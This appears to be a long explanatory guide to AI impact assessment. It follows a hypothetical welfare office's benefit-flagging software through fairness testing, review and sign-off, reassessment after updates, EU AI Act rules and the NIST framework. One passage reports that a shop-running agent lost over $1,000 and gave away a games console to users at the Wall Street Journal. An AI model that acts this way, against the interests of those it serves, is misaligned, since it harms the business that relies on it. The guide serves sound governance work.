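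The office writes the rule when it knows least about the system, and it may later learn something that makes the rule look unwise. It can allow for this by letting someone more senior than the usual approver grant exceptions, each with written reasons and an expiry date. Before granting one, that person should ask whether the office would still have wanted to change the rule if the results had favoured the software.

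Australia's Department of Finance has published a clear, strict rule of this kind. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* commits the department to refusing any AI use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, and to deferring deployment where the remaining risk is uncertain. Finance also states that it doesn't use AI for administrative decisions or fraud detection, so it has not had to apply the rule to a case like the welfare office's.

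If only systems rated "low" are approved, teams will also have a reason to choose that rating, and the definitions may be loose enough to allow it. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes minor discrimination as limited instances affecting a small number of people, and moderate discrimination as causing noticeable harm to certain people or groups. The welfare office could argue that its roughly 250 extra needless investigations in group B fit either description. It would do better to define "low" in numbers before it starts testing.

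### Who reviews and who signs

The reviewer judges whether the assessment is sound, and the approving official decides whether to go ahead. The US federal memo requires both, and the reviewer must come from outside the development team. But an outside reviewer may still have no influence. For example, a junior analyst from another team might report the problem in group B and get no response.

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, uses the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get things changed. The guidance is voluntary, concerns banks' own losses and excludes generative AI, but the three conditions apply just as well to a welfare office.

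Standing is the hardest of these to arrange. The office can help by giving the reviewer the raw test data, sending the reviewer's comments unedited to the approving official, and blocking the launch until the team has answered them. The reviewer should not report to the person who promised the minister an April launch.

The approving official accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), but most of it falls on other people. The official should therefore sign a specific statement of harm, which they would consider more carefully than "residual risk: low". If a redesigned version only just met the fairness limit, and 5% of wrongly flagged applicants still lost payments, the statement could read: "About 1,500 applicants a year who have made no error will have to send us documents. We expect about 75 of them to lose three weeks of payments."

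An official can block a project only if it can't go ahead without their signature. Canada's process requires more senior approval for riskier systems, and Friedler and Selbst observe that this requirement is the process's only solid barrier to deployment. A senior official has less at stake in any one project and can better withstand complaints about a delay. But a department head may have ten minutes for the file and will rely heavily on whoever wrote the summary.

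That summary may matter more than the other 80 pages. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of summary with 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each received either a full assessment report or a short card describing the system's risks and benefits in plain terms, and wrote an email for or against a proposed system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers had designed the card themselves, and better emails don't necessarily mean better decisions, but the result supports giving officials a short summary. In the welfare office, the summary should open with the failed fairness test and the reviewer's objections, and the reviewer should check it before it goes to the officials.

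It is less clear whether the manager who runs the service should sign. The head of benefits controls the staff who will carry out the safeguards, but gets credit for the savings. The head of benefits could sign for the safeguards while someone else approves the launch. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends spreading such duties among several officers where feasible, and recording who can stop the system in an emergency. It lets each agency decide what role the approving officer has in the project.

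Organizations sometimes face pressure to launch a system before finishing its review. The Federal Reserve accepts this for urgent business needs if the bank limits the model's use or watches it more closely. A bank that does so mostly risks its own money, whereas a welfare office would risk the money of applicants, who have no say in the matter. Australia's stricter rule therefore suits a welfare office better. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements oblige agencies to finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before they deploy.

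### Internal or outside reviewers

An internal reviewer already knows how the office works. She may know, for example, that investigators rarely question a flag, which an outsider might take weeks to discover. She costs little and can repeat the review when something changes. But she may find it harder to be critical, because she has to work with the project team next year and her director may have paid for the software.

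Outside reviewers don't have that problem, and a small office may have nobody else who can test a model properly. But they cost more, need access to confidential files, and may know statistics well but little about housing benefit. They also aren't always independent, because a consultancy that hopes to win the office's next contract has a reason to be agreeable. The top level of Srivastava's independence scale requires an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. The lower levels are, in descending order, an internal unit with its own reporting line, a separate team in the same reporting line as the project team, and the project team itself.

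The Federal Reserve argues that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on the reviewer's place in the organisation. That is a fair warning against hiring an outsider who only skims the file, but reviewers find it hard to stay rigorous when their boss wants a particular answer. For most systems, an internal unit with its own reporting line is probably good enough. The welfare office should pay for an outsider, or borrow a specialist from another public body, because its software can leave families without income. Whoever does the review should recalculate at least one important result from the raw data.

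### R-BED

Srivastava's Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED), proposed in November 2026, is a method for getting from test results to a decision. It keeps three separate records. The first is the test result, which contains the counts and their uncertainty. The second is the evidence assessment, which labels each claim about the system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The third is the authorisation decision, which is to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate (fix and retest) or stop.

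The welfare office claims that neither group's false positive rate is more than 1.25 times the other's. If the office has checked 400 correct applications per group, the interval for the ratio includes 1.25, so the claim is unresolved. With 1,600 per group, the whole interval is above 1.25, so the claim is refuted. R-BED doesn't allow full deployment if a claim that matters to the decision is refuted, or if one is unresolved and the possible harm is severe or irreversible, as an eviction would be.

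The same caution applies to tests that find no failures at all. Suppose the office tests whether payments really continue during a check, and they do in every case. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a limit, the office needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5% at the limit:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
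|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Twenty-nine tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under 10%. With 2,250 flagged applications a year, that rate could mean more than 200 stopped payments. The office has to choose the highest failure rate it will accept before testing, because that limit determines how much testing it needs.

R-BED has eight rules for approving a system, and most are ordinary good practice. An approval names an official, expires on a set date and lists the changes that would end it early. Where the possible harm is serious, the approver can't also be the evaluator or the business owner. The residual risk needs an upper limit or an explicit statement that nobody can estimate it, and it can't simply be recorded as zero.

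Srivastava does not claim that R-BED improves decisions or outcomes. Its only worked example is an invented customer service agent that issues refunds, and nobody knows how much work the records would take in a real organisation. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether independent reviewers find failures that builders miss, and whether the rules stop bad decisions without stopping many good ones. Srivastava concedes that a file can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Even so, an office could adopt the three records without the rest of R-BED, which would make it harder for a manager to present "we found no failures" as "the system is safe".

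### Publishing, filing or keeping the assessment

If an assessment stays inside the organisation, the people writing it can be frank about a bad vendor or an understaffed appeals team. The US Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). But frankness does little good if the only readers are people who want the project to go ahead. Internal documents can also be disclosed in court, so writers may be guarded anyway. The Digital Transformation Agency warns officials to record only the subject of any legal advice, because including its content could waive the agency's right to keep it confidential.

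Filing an assessment confidentially with a regulator, as the EU will require for fundamental rights impact assessments, adds a reader who can punish the organisation. A regulator can also compare 40 banks' assessments of the same credit software and notice that one bank has left out a harm that the other 39 describe. Vendors have less reason to object, since competitors won't see the file. These benefits depend on the regulator having staff to read the assessments, and credit applicants can't check whether anyone has read them.

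Publishing an assessment lets applicants, journalists and other public bodies examine it. In Canada this happens before a system goes into production, early enough for an objection to matter. Publication probably also makes assessments less candid, since few officials want to publish a sentence that could end up in a newspaper. It is hard to know how large this effect is. Canada's published employment insurance assessment was evasive about trade-offs, but the same team might have been just as evasive in private.

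The welfare office should publish most of its assessment, including the error rates for each group, the options it rejected, the reviewer's conclusions and the conditions of approval. It can keep the exact cut-off, and anything else that would help people evade checks, in an unpublished annex for the regulator or auditor. The office should decide in advance what may go in the annex, so that embarrassing results don't end up there too.

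### Signs that an assessment is only a formality

| Sign | What it may mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment is dated after the contract | The office chose the product before studying its harms | Earlier drafts, or a clause that lets the office leave the contract |
| Safeguards have no owner | Nobody will notice when they lapse | A name, a budget and the date of the last check |
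| Several systems have identical text | The author filled in a template without studying each system | Harms and figures specific to this system |
| There is no rejected option | The team made the comparison after choosing | The alternatives considered and the reasons for dropping them |
| The reviewer comes from the project team | The reviewer has a stake in approval | The reviewer's reporting line and written objections |

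Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a late date may only reflect the confusion about timing that FAS found among US agencies.

Identical text needs the most care, because software can easily find it but can't determine whether it matters. A public tracker of Australian agencies' AI transparency statements marks passages that agencies share. In the Department of Finance's statement, the label "Shared with 18 other agencies" appears beside the title, and the tracker marks a few routine passages as template language. These are general statements about policy, where shared wording is normal. Two offices that buy the same product can also reasonably share a technical description. But they should not share a paragraph about who could be harmed, because their applicants and appeals differ.

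Signs in one assessment matter less than the record across many. If an organisation has completed 60 assessments and approved all 60 systems unchanged, an outsider should ask what purpose the assessments served. They may have led teams to drop their worst ideas before writing them up, which would be a benefit, but then there should be some abandoned drafts or at least someone who remembers the projects.

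## Repeating the assessment each year and after changes

The first assessment is mostly a forecast. When the welfare office repeats it a year later, it can check that forecast against records of the system's use. A team learns nothing from those records if it only changes the date on last year's file and writes "no significant issues arose".

### What a year of use adds

The office approved the software for ranking housing benefit applications. The team may find in the access logs that somebody also used it to score 1,100 disability benefit applications in March, or that caseworkers opened 300 scores, which they should never see. Managers may not know about either, so the team should read the logs before interviewing anyone.

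A low number of appeals can mean that the software makes few mistakes or that people don't know they can object. Suppose 34 of the 1,050 people wrongly flagged in group A appealed, but only 4 of the 400 in group B. The appeal rate in A is about three times the rate in B, which the total of 38 appeals would not show. People in B may not understand the letter or may not trust the office. The team should also ask local advice centres about complaints and incidents, since many people go there instead of to the office.

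The office promised that payments would continue during checks. To find out whether they did, it should look at the payment records for a random sample of flagged files, because the payments team may sincerely believe it is keeping the promise even if it isn't. The office should also compare this year's applicants with those in its test data, for example by counting how many have several employers or need an interpreter.

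Finally, the office has to ask whether the software is still worth having. If the office has rewritten question 14 on the application form, which caused a third of the errors, the software has fewer errors to find but still wrongly flags about as many people. This weakens the case for keeping it, even though the software hasn't changed. Comparing it with the old process also gets harder each year, because investigators no longer choose files by experience and may lose the skill. The office can keep a baseline by letting them pick a few hundred files a year without seeing the scores.

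Not every part of the assessment needs new work. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, cites the EU's general guide to product rules. Under that guide, a company that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification leaves alone. The welfare office could divide its work in a similar way:

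| Part of the assessment | In the repeat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for each group | Measure again | New cases, including a random sample of unflagged files |
| What staff do with flags | Measure again | Override rates and time spent on each file |
| Appeals, complaints and incidents | Measure again | Numbers and outcomes for each group |
| People affected | Measure again | This year's applicants compared with the test data |
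| Benefits and costs | Measure again | Waiting times, errors found and staff hours, compared with the forecast |
| Purpose and limits of use | Confirm | Access logs |
| Safeguards | Confirm | Random files and payment records |
| Model version and settings | Confirm | The vendor's written statement and the office's own tests |
| Responsible officials | Confirm | Names of people who still hold the posts |
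| Description of the process | Carry forward if unchanged | A note from someone who does the work |
| Origin of the training data | Carry forward unless the vendor has retrained the model | The vendor's written statement |
| Consultation and rejected options | Carry forward unless the applicants or the alternatives have changed | The original record |

Anything the office carries forward should keep its original date. If a consultation from 2026 appears undated in the 2029 assessment, readers will assume that someone talked to applicants recently.

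### A yearly date or a trigger

A yearly assessment is good for catching slow drift. If the vendor updates the software every month and each update raises the false positive rate in group B by 0.3 percentage points, no single update will seem worth a review, but after a year the rate will have risen from 8.4% to 12%. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, but would weigh this against the extra burden.

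The office could catch this drift sooner by comparing each version with the one it approved, instead of with last month's. But comparing scores won't reveal that the appeals phone line has closed or that the newest investigators were never trained. Someone has to check these things directly, and scheduling the assessment makes that more likely.

If an office reviews a system only once a year, a problem can go unnoticed for months. Suppose an update in early February doubles the wrong flags in group B from 400 a year to 800. If the next review is in early December, the update will have caused about 330 needless investigations by then. An office that tests every update could find the problem the same week.

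That depends on knowing about the update. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how organisations in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications, so the buyer needs to cover this in the contract. The welfare office could require ten working days' notice of each update, the vendor's test results, and the right to stay on the old version until it finishes its own tests. It could also keep 500 old applications as a fixed test set and score them every Monday. If the software normally gives the same application the same score, any difference means somebody has changed something, even if the office wasn't notified.

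The fixed set won't show that the applicants have changed, so the triggers should include events outside the software, such as a new benefit rule, a cut in appeals staff or a serious complaint.

Triggers can also delay improvements. A vendor that discovers its software misreads seasonal workers' payslips might hold back the fix if every change leads to months of paperwork. CERRE makes a similar argument against defining substantial modification too broadly. The concern is reasonable, although CERRE's series of papers had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition.

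The amount of reassessment should depend on the change. For a minor update, the office might only run the fixed test set and record the result. It would repeat the tests for each group if error rates could have changed, and reopen the whole assessment if the purpose, the people affected or the safeguards had changed.

It can also agree some changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe a US model for medical software called a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes a manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. The welfare office could approve yearly retraining this way, provided error rates stay within its limits.

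Doing both is hardest for small deployers. A town with 400 housing applications a year, a quarter of them from group B, would see about eight wrong flags in that group at a rate of 8.4%. Eight cases are too few for a useful comparison. The town could ask the vendor to pool results from similar customers. It could then spend a day or two each year checking how its staff use the software, whether the safeguards work and what people complain about, since only the town can check these.

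With that allowance, there is a strong case for combining yearly reviews with tests after changes. Every high-risk system should get at least a short review each year, and specified changes should trigger tests when they happen. A deployer that can run only one full set of tests a year should run it after the biggest change and keep the yearly review short.

### When an update is substantial

For the office's own assessment, a modification is substantial if it makes the earlier findings misleading. In the AI Act, the term determines when a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial under the act if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. The act then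 treats the changed system as a new one, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the provider has to wait for a new certificate. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider.

An update can therefore pass the legal test and still make the office's error rates out of date. CERRE works through several changes to hiring software that are easy to translate to welfare:

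| Change | Substantial under the AI Act? | What the welfare office should do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model on recent data of the same kind | No, if planned in the first conformity assessment and within its limits; otherwise it depends on the effect | Repeat the tests for each group |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside its product | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it | Repeat all the performance tests |
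| The system keeps learning from use | No, if the provider set out the changes in advance and documented them | Save dated versions and test them at fixed intervals |
| The office lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear | Recalculate the error rates before using the new cut-off |
| The office extends the software from housing to disability benefit | Unclear, because both are public benefits | Do a new assessment for disability benefit |

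The vendor can influence these answers when it writes the first conformity assessment, because planning for more kinds of change there means fewer later updates count as substantial. A buyer should ask for the list of planned changes before signing.

The office's duty to update its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can apply even if the provider has no new duties. The European Commission has published a draft notice on when to carry out a FRIA, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. It also planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming.

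When a provider updates a general-purpose language model, there may be no earlier conformity assessment to compare it with. CERRE points out that without one, the test for substantial modification doesn't work in the same way. An office that uses such a model to summarise letters then has only its own tests as a baseline. It should keep the 300 letters it used in those tests and run them through the new model, because the product name may stay the same when the underlying model changes.

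Learning in use also creates a data problem, because a model that learns from the files investigators open learns mainly about people it has already flagged. Adding the random sample of unflagged files to the training data would help, as long as the office keeps some of them back for testing. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that two copies of the same system can come to behave differently at different sites, partly because the local data differ. Test results from one district may then be weak evidence of how the system performs in another.

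Updating one system can also make another system perform worse, even if the second hasn't changed. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor improves the first system for elderly patients, and the update falls within its planned changes. But the update slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may get worse. The welfare office should therefore list the systems that feed its software and treat updates to them as triggers for reassessment too.

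Staff also have to relearn the software. Investigators who have learned that scores above 90 usually come from a misread payslip may keep dismissing those scores after the vendor fixes the fault. Ferrario and Hatherley call the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't tell why the same input now gives a different output. They argue for telling users only about changes large enough to affect how much to rely on the system, because notices about every update would overload them. Their proposal is conceptual, but the welfare office could apply it by showing investigators ten familiar files whose scores have changed and explaining why.

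### Agents that gain new tools

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as looking up records and sending letters. Suppose the office has an agent that reads applications and drafts requests for documents, and the vendor then adds a tool for emailing employers to confirm wages. The model is the same, but an employer can now learn that an employee has claimed benefits. The assessors had no reason to consider this harm in the first assessment.

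*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's choice among documented tools is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and assessed that behaviour beforehand. A change to the model through learning after deployment may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest cases are those in which nobody decides to change anything, such as when an agent combines two permitted tools in an unexpected way or builds up a memory across sessions that gradually alters what it does.

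On this reading, adding an email tool that was not in the tested catalogue could well count as a substantial modification. Even if it does not, the office should reopen its own assessment, because the people affected and the possible harms have changed.

To make gradual change visible, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, limiting how much its behaviour may change before it is reassessed, and writing down how to decide whether a change is substantial. It also concludes that providers cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if they can't trace gradual changes in its behaviour. It describes the relevant requirements as already binding, but the Omnibus has since postponed them, so this conclusion will apply from December 2027.

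Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and a fairly stable risk afterwards, and that agents often have neither. They describe an agent that the AI company Anthropic set up to run a small shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. A new set of users was enough to change the result, so moving an agent to another office should trigger a review even if its tools stay the same.

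An office that wants to judge a change before making it will usually start with its logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out what logs can establish. Their method replays each logged task under the proposed rule up to the first step where the agent's course would differ:

- If there is no such step, the log already contains the result.
- If the new rule would stop the agent there, the organisation can calculate the result from what had happened so far and the value it puts on a stopped task.
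- If the agent would carry on differently, the log may not show what happens next. The organisation then needs similar logged cases or a rerun from a saved state, or it has to settle for a range.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on agents running commands in a test environment, using two safety rules that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to approve either rule, because it contained no refusals. Rerunning only the tasks that each rule would have blocked led to the same decisions as live tests. Since the log already existed, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide would have needed.

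A new email tool raises the same difficulty, because the old logs contain no emails to employers and no replies. The office would have to rerun a sample of past applications in a copy of its system, with invented employers, before letting the agent contact real ones.

It also has to decide in advance what its logs will record. If the log records that a family lost a payment but not at which step, nobody can tell whether a rule that stopped the agent at step six would have prevented the loss. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, leaving out this timing raised the upper limit they could put on harm by as much as 2.5 times. The method also assumes that everything else stays the same, so the old logs are a poor guide if the vendor has changed another tool without notice.

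### The welfare office's second year

After the first year's results, the vendor corrected how the software reads payslips from several employers and retrained it. Suppose the office used the new version in the second year, with payments continuing during every check. For a clean comparison, assume the same numbers of applications and errors as before, and that somebody again checked every application. The results for group A are unchanged. Those for group B are:

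| Group B | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 600 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 150 | 130 |
| Missed | 100 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Ratio to group A's rate | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| Recall | 60% | 52% |
| Precision | 20% | 25% |

The assessment should report the benefits and harms of retraining in the same paragraph. Otherwise, a manager could truthfully report only that needless investigations in group B fell by a third and the ratio is now under the limit of 1.25, while a critic could truthfully report only that the software now misses nearly half the group's incorrect applications. The assessment should say: "Needless investigations in group B fell from 600 to 400. The group's false positive rate is now 8.4%, 1.14 times group A's. The software found 130 of the group's 250 incorrect applications, down from 150. Group A's results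 did not change."

The office missed 20 more errors in order to avoid 200 needless investigations. That looks worthwhile given how much an investigation can harm a family, but it depends on what the errors were. If most of the applicants whose errors were missed claimed slightly too much, the office bears most of the loss. If they claimed too little, they are going without money they are owed, and the office should report how many there are.

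Chance would almost never produce a fall from 600 to 400, but it could plausibly explain the fall from 150 to 130. A real office would know even less about the smaller fall. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged applications from group B, it would find about 27 errors, compared with about 24 the year before, and could easily dismiss the difference.

The office should also check whether retraining itself reduced the wrong flags. The new version flags 220 fewer people in group B, and raising the old version's cut-off would also have reduced wrong flags. The office can test this by running the old version on the second-year applications, with a cut-off for group B that produces 530 flags. If the old version also finds about 130 errors, the new one is no better at telling correct applications from incorrect ones. The office need not use separate cut-offs outside this analysis.

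Both groups now face fewer needless investigations than under the old process, which led to 550 in group B. The ratio of 1.14 is within the limit for this year's applicants, but it is less certain as a forecast for next year, with a 95% interval from about 1.02 to 1.28. Because the interval includes 1.25, the office's rule allows only a pilot.

Cutting back to a pilot would return most applicants to the old process, which is worse for both groups. This is a good case for a written exception from a senior official. The exception could let the office keep using the software for six months, provided payments continue during checks and the vendor investigates the missed errors in group B.

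## How the assessment fits NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

An impact assessment covers one system in one use. The welfare office may also have a chatbot, a tool that summarises letters and a model that forecasts caseloads. Somebody has to know these exist, decide which need an assessment and make sure those assessments are done. A risk management framework is a published method for doing this across all of an organisation's AI systems. The main US example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote under a 2020 act of Congress.

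The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size and sector, whether they build AI or only use it. It has no pass mark, and organisations can't be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. It mentions impact assessment as one way to understand possible harms in a particular setting, so an organisation that follows the framework still has to do the assessment.

### The four functions

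The central part of the framework is a list of outcomes, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains 72 of these outcomes, called subcategories, in four groups called functions:

- Govern (19 subcategories) covers the whole organisation, including its policies, roles, training and dealings with suppliers.
- Map (18) covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
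- Measure (22) covers testing the system and tracking its risks over time.
- Manage (13) covers deciding what to do about the risks, then monitoring the system and responding when something goes wrong.

The subcategories describe results, so organisations can choose how to achieve them. A town with four AI systems could keep its inventory in a spreadsheet, while a ministry with 300 would need a database and someone to maintain it. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which is voluntary too.

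Most users would set up Govern first, then move to Map and then to Measure or Manage. But the order isn't fixed, and they should return to earlier work when something changes. They may also use only some of the subcategories. The framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". This flexibility suits a small town, but it also lets a large organisation leave out actions it finds inconvenient.

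Under the framework, an organisation decides twice whether to go ahead, first after Map, before it has paid for much testing, and again in Manage, once it has results. At the first decision, the welfare office could have considered whether a clearer application form would make the software unnecessary.

### Matching the assessment to the subcategories

The table shows where each part of the welfare office's assessment fits. It paraphrases the subcategories and leaves out many that overlap.

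| Part of the assessment | Subcategory | What it calls for | Example from the welfare office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting | Map 1.1 | The intended purpose, users, setting and assumptions, and possible good and bad effects | The software ranks housing benefit applications for investigators |
| Data | Map 2.3 | How the organisation selected its data, and whether they are representative and suitable | Investigators chose the past cases, so most applicants are missing |
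| Benefits | Map 3.1 | The system's potential benefits | A shorter wait for a first payment |
| Costs of errors | Map 3.2 | The costs of expected or actual errors, including costs other than money | Weeks without payment, and the shame of an investigation |
| Limits of use | Map 3.3 | The scope of the system's use | Housing benefit only |
| Human oversight | Map 3.5 | A defined process for oversight, and an assessment of that process | Investigators read the application before they see the score |
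| Severity and likelihood | Map 5.1 | The likelihood and magnitude of each effect, using evidence such as past uses and outside feedback | The number of stopped payments expected each year |
| Unknowns | Measure 1.1 | A record of the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure | The vendor's refusal to disclose whether postcode affects the score |
| Independent review | Measure 1.3 | Regular assessments involving people who were not front-line developers of the system | A reviewer who doesn't report to the project's director |
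| Performance | Measure 2.3 | Results from conditions similar to real use | The background test on 20,000 applications |
| Fairness | Measure 2.11 | An evaluation of fairness and bias, with a record of the results | The false positive rates for groups A and B |
| Decision | Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | The decision to redesign the software |
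| Residual risk | Manage 1.4 | A record of the remaining risks to buyers and end users | The statement that the approving official signs |
| Alternatives | Manage 2.1 | Workable alternatives without AI, and the resources needed to manage the risks | A clearer question 14 on the form |
| Switching off | Manage 2.4 | A way to deactivate a system that doesn't work as intended, and people responsible for doing so | A named officer who can stop the scores |
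| Monitoring and appeals | Manage 4.1 | A plan for feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents and changes | Appeal rates for each group, and weekly runs of the fixed test set |
| Consultation | Govern 5.1 | A policy for collecting and using feedback from outside the team | The longer deadline for sending documents |
| Repeating the assessment | Govern 1.5 | Ongoing monitoring and periodic review, at a frequency the organisation chooses | The yearly review |
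| Inventory | Govern 1.6 | A way to keep an inventory of AI systems | A list that includes the chatbot and the letter summaries |
| Record of effects | Govern 4.2 | A record of risks and possible effects, which teams also share more widely | The published assessment |

An office that has done a thorough assessment already has most of the evidence it needs for Map and Measure. However, an office can meet a subcategory with much weaker work, so meeting the subcategories does not show that it has done a thorough assessment.

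Measure 2.11, the fairness subcategory, does not specify a fairness measure, a sample size or a limit. An office that recorded the first-year ratio of 1.71 between the groups' false positive rates and launched the software anyway would still have met it. Measure 2.6, the safety subcategory, is stricter because it requires that the remaining risk not exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate. The welfare office could apply the same condition to fairness by writing its limit of 1.25 into its policy.

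The wording of Manage 1.4 could also mislead a literal reader. It covers residual risks to "end users", who in this case are the investigators, not the applicants, and NIST lists end users and affected communities separately in other subcategories. The office should still include residual risks to the applicants.

Map 5.1 is more helpful because it calls for both the likelihood and the magnitude of each effect. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two but doesn't prescribe a formula, so an office could still rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, despite the drawbacks of that method.

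The framework also calls for a baseline when AI is meant to support or replace human work. NIST acknowledges that a baseline is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The welfare office's first-year comparison with its own investigators provides one.

### What it adds to a single assessment

The inventory is probably the most useful addition, because an office can't assess a system it doesn't know it has. If a manager starts using a general-purpose language model to judge applicants, no new purchase prompts an assessment, and a list of the software the office has bought would include the model but not this use of it. The office would be more likely to find out if it listed uses as well as products and regularly asked each team about them.

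Govern also covers who does what when there is a problem. An investigator might notice on a Friday that every recently flagged file contains the same misread payslip. The assessment may record that the office can switch the software off, but she needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to act before Monday. Govern 2.1 calls for clear roles and lines of communication, and Govern 2.2 calls for training, so that she would know to report the fault. If other departments use the same vendor, the information sharing in Govern 4.3 should mean that they hear about it too.

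Govern 1.7 also calls for a safe way to retire a system. If the welfare office turned off the scores, hundreds of investigations might be half finished, newer investigators might never have chosen a file themselves, and applicants who were appealing would still need the records. Govern 6.2 calls for a plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. An assessment could cover both, but writing these plans once for the organisation is easier than writing them for every system.

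Organisations can also combine AI risks with their other risks, and a draft guide on this is open for comment until 7 December 2026. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the guide would help organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Such a comparison might help the office get money for a better appeals line. But the conversion could leave out harm to applicants that costs the office nothing. The office should therefore accompany any financial figure with the number of families expected to lose payments.

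### What it leaves open

NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk. Where no law or sector rule sets one either, each organisation should define its own "risk tolerance", meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This approach works less well for a welfare office, where most of the risk falls on applicants.

A single limit for every kind of AI would be hard to set, since an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be disastrous in benefit payments. NIST also concedes that the framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved. Because of this flexibility, two welfare offices could get the same test results from the same software, and one could launch it while the other refused, yet both could correctly claim to follow the framework.

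The framework is also vague about who can block a launch. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and Measure 1.3 calls for reviewers who didn't build the system. But neither gives those reviewers that power or requires the executives to read their objections. An organisation that relies on the NIST framework has to add the independent review and signed risk acceptance that the US federal memo requires.

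The framework also sets no yearly deadline. NIST recommends testing systems before deployment and "regularly" while they are in operation, and Govern 1.5 leaves the frequency of periodic review to the organisation. That review covers the risk management process and its outcomes, so an organisation might update its AI policy every year without reassessing any individual system. An office that wants yearly assessments should state in its policy that each high-risk system must have one.

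A profile is a good place to settle all of this. In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a profile applies the functions and subcategories to a particular setting, according to the framework user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The welfare office could write one for all software that scores applicants, so that the next assessment starts from agreed limits. The profile might choose 25 subcategories, set the limit of 1.25 for the ratio of false positive rates, name the person who can refuse a launch and require a review every 12 months.

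### The version in force

Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still current, but a revision is under way. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed this among its tasks in March, and no revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

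Govern 3 is the most obvious target because it concerns diversity in the workforce and in the teams that make decisions about risk. It also includes a subcategory on the roles of people who oversee AI, which would need a new place if NIST removed the category. NIST may also remove the reference to demographic diversity in Map 1.2, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, doesn't use any of the terms in the instruction, so it could stay unchanged. The welfare office can still compare error rates between groups, whichever of these changes NIST makes.

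Organisations should record which version of the framework they used, because a revision could renumber its subcategories. They should cite "AI RMF 1.0, Map 5.1", for example, because "NIST Map 5.1" might be unclear by 2029. Under the framework's versioning system, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST had also planned a formal review, with outside input, by 2028.

NIST published a generative AI profile in July 2024 for software that writes text or produces images. NIST describes it as a way to identify the risks particular to generative AI and to choose actions that suit the organisation's goals. The welfare office would use it for the tool that summarises letters, but would still have to test the tool on its own applicants' letters.

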